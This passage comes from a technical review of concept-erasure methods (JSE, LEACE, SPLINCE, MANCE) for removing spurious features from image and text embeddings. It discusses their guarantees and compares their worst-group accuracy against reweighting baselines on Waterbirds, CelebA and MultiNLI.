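JSE has the opposite weakness of not providing linear guardedness, because it keeps z₂. In training data with noise-free labels and ρ = 0.8, the sign of z₂ matches the spurious label about 80 percent of the time, while LEACE reduces this to 50 percent. Refining JSE's tests could not let it both keep z₂ and guard the spurious label, because a linear method that guards this label can keep only z₂ − ρz₁ and the noise.

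LEACE's guarantee against linear classifiers has limits in practice. *Linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2023) showed that, under certain assumptions, a later classifier for a binary task cannot recover a guarded concept, but one with more than two classes sometimes can, by combining its outputs. Non-linear methods may also find traces of the concept. In *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, Johansson found that after such a projection, examples tend to lie near examples with the opposite label. This pattern is regular enough that a method can sometimes use it to reconstruct the original labels. Even so, LEACE's guarantee is precise, while JSE provides no bound on how much of the spurious concept remains predictable.

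### SPLINCE: guardedness with protection for the task

SPLINCE, the 2025 follow-up to JSE, restores the guarantee and tries to protect the main task in another way. Let c_sp and c_mt be the covariances of the embedding with the spurious and main-task labels. Holstege and colleagues look for a projection P that satisfies

P c_sp = 0 and P c_mt = c_mt.

The first condition gives linear guardedness, as in LEACE. The second preserves the covariance between the embedding and the main-task label. Of the many projections that satisfy both, SPLINCE changes the embeddings least. It is an *oblique* projection, meaning it does not move embeddings at right angles to the subspace where they end up.

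On the toy data, c_mt points along (ρ, 1), and working out the two conditions gives

(ρ, 1) · (z₂ − ρz₁) / (1 − ρ²).

SPLINCE thus keeps the same combination as LEACE, z₂ − ρz₁, but scales it up and places it along a different direction. At ρ = 0.8, it turns the example (1, 1) into (0.44, 0.56), where LEACE gives (0, 0.2). The two projections have the same kernel, so after retraining without regularisation both methods make the same predictions, including the same errors when the correlation disappears. SPLINCE therefore can't replace JSE when the aim is to stay accurate after the correlation changes.

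SPLINCE can help when the later layers stay frozen or when the new classifier trains with regularisation. A penalty on large weights suppresses a weak signal more than a strong one, and SPLINCE keeps the main-task signal strong. However, errors in the estimated covariances grow with the stretching factor 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 2.8 at a correlation of ρ = 0.8 and 5.3 at ρ = 0.9. If the two covariance vectors point in the same direction, no projection can satisfy both conditions.

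SPLINCE is a natural fit for language models, because the layers after the edit usually stay unchanged. But preserving a covariance inside the network does not guarantee that those layers behave as they did before, so a change in the output after SPLINCE is not reliable evidence of what information the original model used.

Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE did better than the methods they compared it with on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labeled by profession and gender, and on Winobias, a test of gender bias in how models interpret pronouns. In the first version of the paper, those methods were LEACE and SAL, a related method that projects out the directions that covary most with the concept. That version does not directly compare SPLINCE with JSE.

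### Protecting concepts without labels

JSE and SPLINCE protect only the concept that has labels. An embedding contains many others, and usually nobody has a list of them. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) try to protect these in *MANCE* by keeping every changed embedding close to the embeddings of real inputs. They assume that natural embeddings lie near a curved surface (a *manifold*) with far fewer dimensions than the whole space, and that moving an embedding off this surface damages other information.

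MANCE trains a non-linear probe to predict the unwanted concept and calculates the direction in which to move each embedding to change the probe's output. It then finds the embedding's nearest neighbours among the unedited embeddings and uses principal component analysis to estimate the directions in which they vary. It keeps only the part of the movement that lies along these directions, giving more weight to those with more variation. Each step is at most a fixed fraction of the average distance to the neighbours. The method trains a new probe after every eight rounds, because removing the most obvious signal can expose a weaker one.

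Avitan and colleagues tested MANCE in 119 text and image settings, covering 13 language models and 40 attributes of celebrity photographs. Adding it to INLP, LEACE and another earlier method made the unwanted concept harder to predict, with little harm to other concepts. Their best version, MANCE++, hid concepts from non-linear probes better than Obliviator, the strongest earlier method, when both had the same limit on lost accuracy for other concepts.

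It is less clear that this would protect a main-task feature that is strongly correlated with the spurious one. If most cows stand on grass, natural embeddings vary mainly between cows on grass and penguins on snow, and an edit along that direction changes both the animal and the background. MANCE++ also starts by applying LEACE, which on the toy data would turn z₂ into z₂ − ρz₁ before the manifold is used. The tests measured how well probes could still predict the removed concept and the others, but not how accurate a classifier is when the correlation changes.

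## How well does it work on images and text?

The toy data satisfy JSE's assumptions by construction, but the embeddings of a trained network may not. Holstege and colleagues therefore also tested JSE on two image datasets and one text dataset, and published the results in July 2024. Each dataset has one main-task concept and one spurious concept:

- **Waterbirds**: the type of bird (waterbird or landbird) and the background (water or land). The pictures are composites of a bird and a photograph of a lake, an ocean or a forest.
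- **CelebA**: hair colour (blond or not) and sex.
- **MultiNLI**: whether two sentences contradict each other, and whether the second one ends in "!!", which Holstege and colleagues added themselves. Other researchers had used negation words such as "never" as the spurious concept, but a negation can be a real sign of contradiction.

The networks were ResNet-50 for images and BERT, a 2018 language model, for sentences. Holstege and colleagues first fine-tuned these general-purpose networks, which means they continued training them on the new task, using the correlated data. They then reduced the embeddings to 300 numbers for images and 100 for text, removed the spurious concept and trained a new final classifier. The training sets contained 4,775 bird pictures, 4,500 portraits and 50,000 sentence pairs. The correlation strength ranged from 0.5 to 0.9 in the training data and was always 0.5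 in the test data.

### Accuracy under strong correlation

At a correlation strength of 0.9, worst-group accuracy was as follows, in percent and averaged over five runs:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSE | 87.8 | 74.4 | 63.4 |
| ERM (no removal) | 72.4 | 55.3 | 49.7 |
| INLP | 71.8 | 57.4 | 48.1 |
| LEACE | 61.1 | 59.6 | 67.6 |
| RLACE | 57.4 | 57.2 | 61.2 |

JSE is much more accurate than the other methods on both image datasets. On Waterbirds, all the methods score between 87 and 88 percent without any correlation, but only JSE stays at that level as the correlation grows. On CelebA, JSE's accuracy falls from 80.9 percent at a correlation strength of 0.5 to 74.4 percent at 0.9, but ordinary training loses much more.

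LEACE and RLACE did worse on Waterbirds than no removal at all, even though each deleted only one direction out of 300. LEACE's classifier was right 69.8 percent of the time when the bird matched its background and 93.3 percent when it did not (each figure is the unweighted average of two groups). Ordinary training gave the opposite pattern, with 95.2 and 75.2 percent. The LEACE formula predicts this reversed use of the background on the toy data, and these results show that it also occurs in real embeddings. JSE scored 90.3 and 89.6 percent, so the background made almost no difference to its classifier.

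On MultiNLI, JSE and LEACE were about equal at a correlation strength of 0.8, with 70.9 and 70.8 percent, but LEACE led by four points at 0.9. Holstege and colleagues suspect that BERT mixes the two concepts in its embeddings during fine-tuning, so no linear method can separate them cleanly. They did not test this directly, but the average accuracies are consistent with it. On Waterbirds, JSE's average accuracy was about 90 percent with or without the correlation. On MultiNLI, it fell from 84.6 to 79.9 percent, and none of the other methods they tried at 0.9 got above 81. If the problem is in the embeddings, a new last layer cannot fix it. Waterbirds is easier in this respect because most of the bird features come from the network's earlier training on ImageNet.

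LEACE's lead on MultiNLI also needs qualifying. Its average accuracy was the same as JSE's (79.8 percent), and it again made most of its mistakes where the labels agreed, getting 68.7 percent right there and 91.0 percent where they differed. On new data that still had the training correlation of 0.9, its classifier would be right only about 71 percent of the time. JSE correctly classified about 88 percent of the contradictions that ended in "!!", so its weakest group was probably one where the labels differed, as with ordinary training. That would fit JSE's rule of leaving a direction in place when it predicts both labels about equally well.

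### What does the removal change?

Worst-group accuracy depends on both how much of the spurious concept remains and how much task information is lost. Holstege and colleagues measured the second effect separately with a "clean" BERT model, which, like the clean classifiers described earlier, does not use the spurious concept. Any drop in its accuracy after the removal therefore means that the method also deleted task features. They report the results only in a graph. They conclude overall that JSE is better than earlier methods at removing only the spurious concept, and the clean test is more directly relevant to that claim than the table above. But a method that deleted nothing would also show no drop, so the test is informative only alongside the worst-group results.

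They also used Grad-CAM, which colours the regions of a picture by how much they raise or lower a class's score. In ResNet-50, the embedding is an average over a coarse grid of positions in the picture, and every later step in this experiment is linear, so the heat map divides the classifier's score among the positions exactly, apart from a constant. The map is less exact at showing which part of the picture produced each share of the score, because the numbers computed at each position also depend on the surrounding area.

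Holstege and colleagues made these maps for networks trained at a correlation strength of 0.9, using three random pictures from each of the four groups. They found that the classifier trained after JSE ignored the background in every group, while those trained after the other methods relied on it. In one example, the classifier trained after INLP used a land background as evidence that a landbird was a waterbird. This agrees with the group accuracies, but the maps are only an illustration, since they cover twelve pictures and were inspected by eye.

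Another experiment used no network and treated the 2,500 pixels of small black-and-white CelebA portraits as the embedding. Each deleted direction is therefore a picture, and the effect of the removal is visible on the face. It is unclear which concept Holstege and colleagues removed. They call smiling the main task but then describe it as the feature that JSE alters, which would mean that the method deleted what it was supposed to keep. Smiling was probably the spurious concept, because in a similar 2025 experiment, which cites the 2024 one as a model, they removed smiling and preserved glasses. SPLINCE, the method tested in 2025, darkened the area around the eyes for people with glasses and lightened it for people without, which exaggerated the feature it was meant to preserve.

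The pixel pictures also compare the methods on different inputs. RLACE did not converge on the full images, so Holstege and colleagues compressed each image to 500 numbers for that method only.

### Reweighting the training examples

Changing how much each training example counts can also counter a spurious correlation, without deleting anything. Holstege and colleagues compared JSE with four such methods. To keep the amount of computation similar, they applied these methods only to the last layer of a network they had already fine-tuned on the correlated data.

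- *Group-weighted ERM* (GW-ERM) samples the training examples so that the main-task and spurious labels are balanced.
- *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (GDRO), the method of Sagawa, Koh, Hashimoto and Liang, minimises the loss of the worst group.
- *Subgroup resampling* (SUBG) cuts every group down to the size of the smallest one.
- *Just train twice* (JTT) gives more weight to examples that a first model got wrong. It needs spurious labels only for the validation set.

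Worst-group accuracy, in percent, was:

| Method | Waterbirds, 0.9 | Waterbirds, 0.95 | CelebA, 0.9 | CelebA, 0.95 | MultiNLI, 0.9 | Toy data, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSE | 87.8 | 83.3 | 74.4 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 80.3 |
| GW-ERM | 87.6 | 86.4 | 77.9 | 76.2 | 68.8 | 73.9 |
| GDRO | 85.9 | 85.1 | 75.8 | 69.4 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| SUBG | 78.3 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 74.6 | 65.1 | 74.3 |
| JTT | 74.9 | 62.7 | 63.4 | 50.2 | 55.2 | 72.3 |

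Holstege and colleagues describe JSE as comparable to these methods or better, except when the correlation is very strong, as at 0.95. This is fair for Waterbirds but overstates JSE's performance on the other two datasets. GW-ERM had higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA at every correlation strength from 0.6 upwards, and on MultiNLI at every strength, including 0.5. The individual gaps are not much larger than the noise (the 3.6-point lead on CelebA at 0.9 is about twice its standard error), but nearly all of them favor GW-ERM. GW-ERM uses the same labels as JSE and is much simpler, since it needs no subspaces, tests or assumption about angles.

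JSE clearly does best on the toy data. Holstege and colleagues' explanation is that reweighting corrects for a change in how the two labels go together, while JSE removes the spurious feature and so should also withstand a change in how that feature relates to the main-task label. These two changes differ in the toy data because each label is only a noisy version of its coordinate.

Balancing the labels goes wrong there because it overcorrects for the spurious label. An example with a high z₁, the spurious coordinate, probably has a spurious label of 1. Few training examples with that spurious label have a main-task label of 0, so GW-ERM gives those few extra weight. For a given z₂, a high z₁ thus becomes evidence against a main-task label of 1, although z₁ has no bearing on that label. The results at ρ = 0.8 show this overcorrection, with GW-ERM right 77.9 percent of the time where the two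 labels agreed and 85.8 percent where they differed.

The real datasets favour reweighting because their test sets contain the same four kinds of example as the training sets, only in different proportions. Reweighting corrects for exactly this change. The toy data favour JSE, since they have perpendicular directions and a correlation between the features themselves. Neither comparison shows how the methods would perform if, for example, the photographs came from a new country where the backgrounds also looked different.

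None of these methods had access to data without the correlation. When such balanced data exist, retraining the last layer on them may work even better. Izmailov and colleagues did this on Waterbirds at a correlation strength of 0.95 and reached 91.1 percent, compared with 83.3 for JSE and 86.4 for GW-ERM. Their training settings also differed, so the balanced data may explain only part of the gap.

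### Fewer labels and more concepts

JSE may have an advantage when spurious labels are scarce. Suppose only 500 pictures have labelled backgrounds. GW-ERM, GDRO and SUBG need a group label for each example, so in this experiment they could train only on those 500. JSE needs the labels only to estimate the spurious subspace, so its final classifier could still learn from the full dataset.

On Waterbirds, JSE had the best overall accuracy with 500, 1,000 and 1,500 labels. Its worst-group accuracy was slightly higher than GW-ERM's on average with 500 and 1,000 labels. On CelebA, JSE had the best worst-group accuracy only with 500 labels. GW-ERM and SUBG did better with 1,000 and 1,500, though the results varied a lot between runs. The benefit is small and depends on the dataset. The spurious correlation was as strong in the labelled pictures as in the rest, so at a strength of 0.9 only about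 50 of 500 would go against it. Someone who can choose which pictures to label might do better by looking for these exceptions.

In the CelebA experiment with two spurious concepts, sex and glasses, GW-ERM had higher worst-group accuracy than JSE. GW-ERM balanced all eight combinations of the three labels. Its worst-group accuracy was 79.4 percent for groups defined by hair colour and sex, and 78.7 percent for groups defined by hair colour and glasses. JSE reached 78.7 and 69.0 percent after removing both concepts, though its overall accuracy was about one point higher.

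Removing sex alone already gave 71.8 percent for hair colour and glasses, so also removing glasses may not have helped, but these figures are too uncertain to tell.

### How strong is the evidence?

Five runs are few, but enough to support the main result on images. At a strength of 0.9, JSE leads the other removal methods by about 15 points on both image datasets, and JSE's own standard errors are 0.4 and 1.5 points. In an earlier version of the paper, Holstege and colleagues averaged 20 runs on the image datasets, using ResNet-50 without fine-tuning, and JSE again outperformed ERM, INLP and RLACE. That comparison did not include LEACE. Smaller differences, such as that between JSE and GDRO on CelebA, are much less certain.

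The choice of settings is a weaker point. Holstege and colleagues selected the learning rate and weight decay at a correlation strength of 0.9 and reused them at every other strength. The results at 0.9 are therefore the most reliable, while those at 0.5 or 0.95 might change with separate tuning. They chose JSE's settings by how well both labels were predicted, but INLP's by how well the spurious label alone was predicted, and they reused INLP's settings for RLACE. INLP and RLACE do not use the main-task label, so this difference follows from how the methods work, but it may have lowered their accuracy somewhat. LEACE has a closed-form solution and needs no such tuning, so tuning cannot explain its poor results on images.

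ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, and BERT, with about 110 million, are small and old by 2026 standards. In all three datasets, both concepts have only two values. It is not known whether a large language model represents a spurious concept and a task in separate directions, and the MultiNLI results give some reason to doubt it.

A brief search found no independent test of JSE. The 2025 paper on SPLINCE, which has the same first author as the JSE paper, does not include JSE in its experiments.

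*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem in CLIP, a newer model that places images and texts in a shared embedding space. Its method splits the embeddings into perpendicular directions, rotates them so that each image depends strongly on only a few, and uses text descriptions to identify the concept each one represents. Deleting the directions that represented backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy by 22.6 percent on a widely used spurious-correlation dataset. Unlike JSE, the method finds concepts without human annotation. The gain cannot be compared with JSE's because the two methods were tested on different networks, but it suggests that perpendicular directions can be useful in more recent embeddings too.
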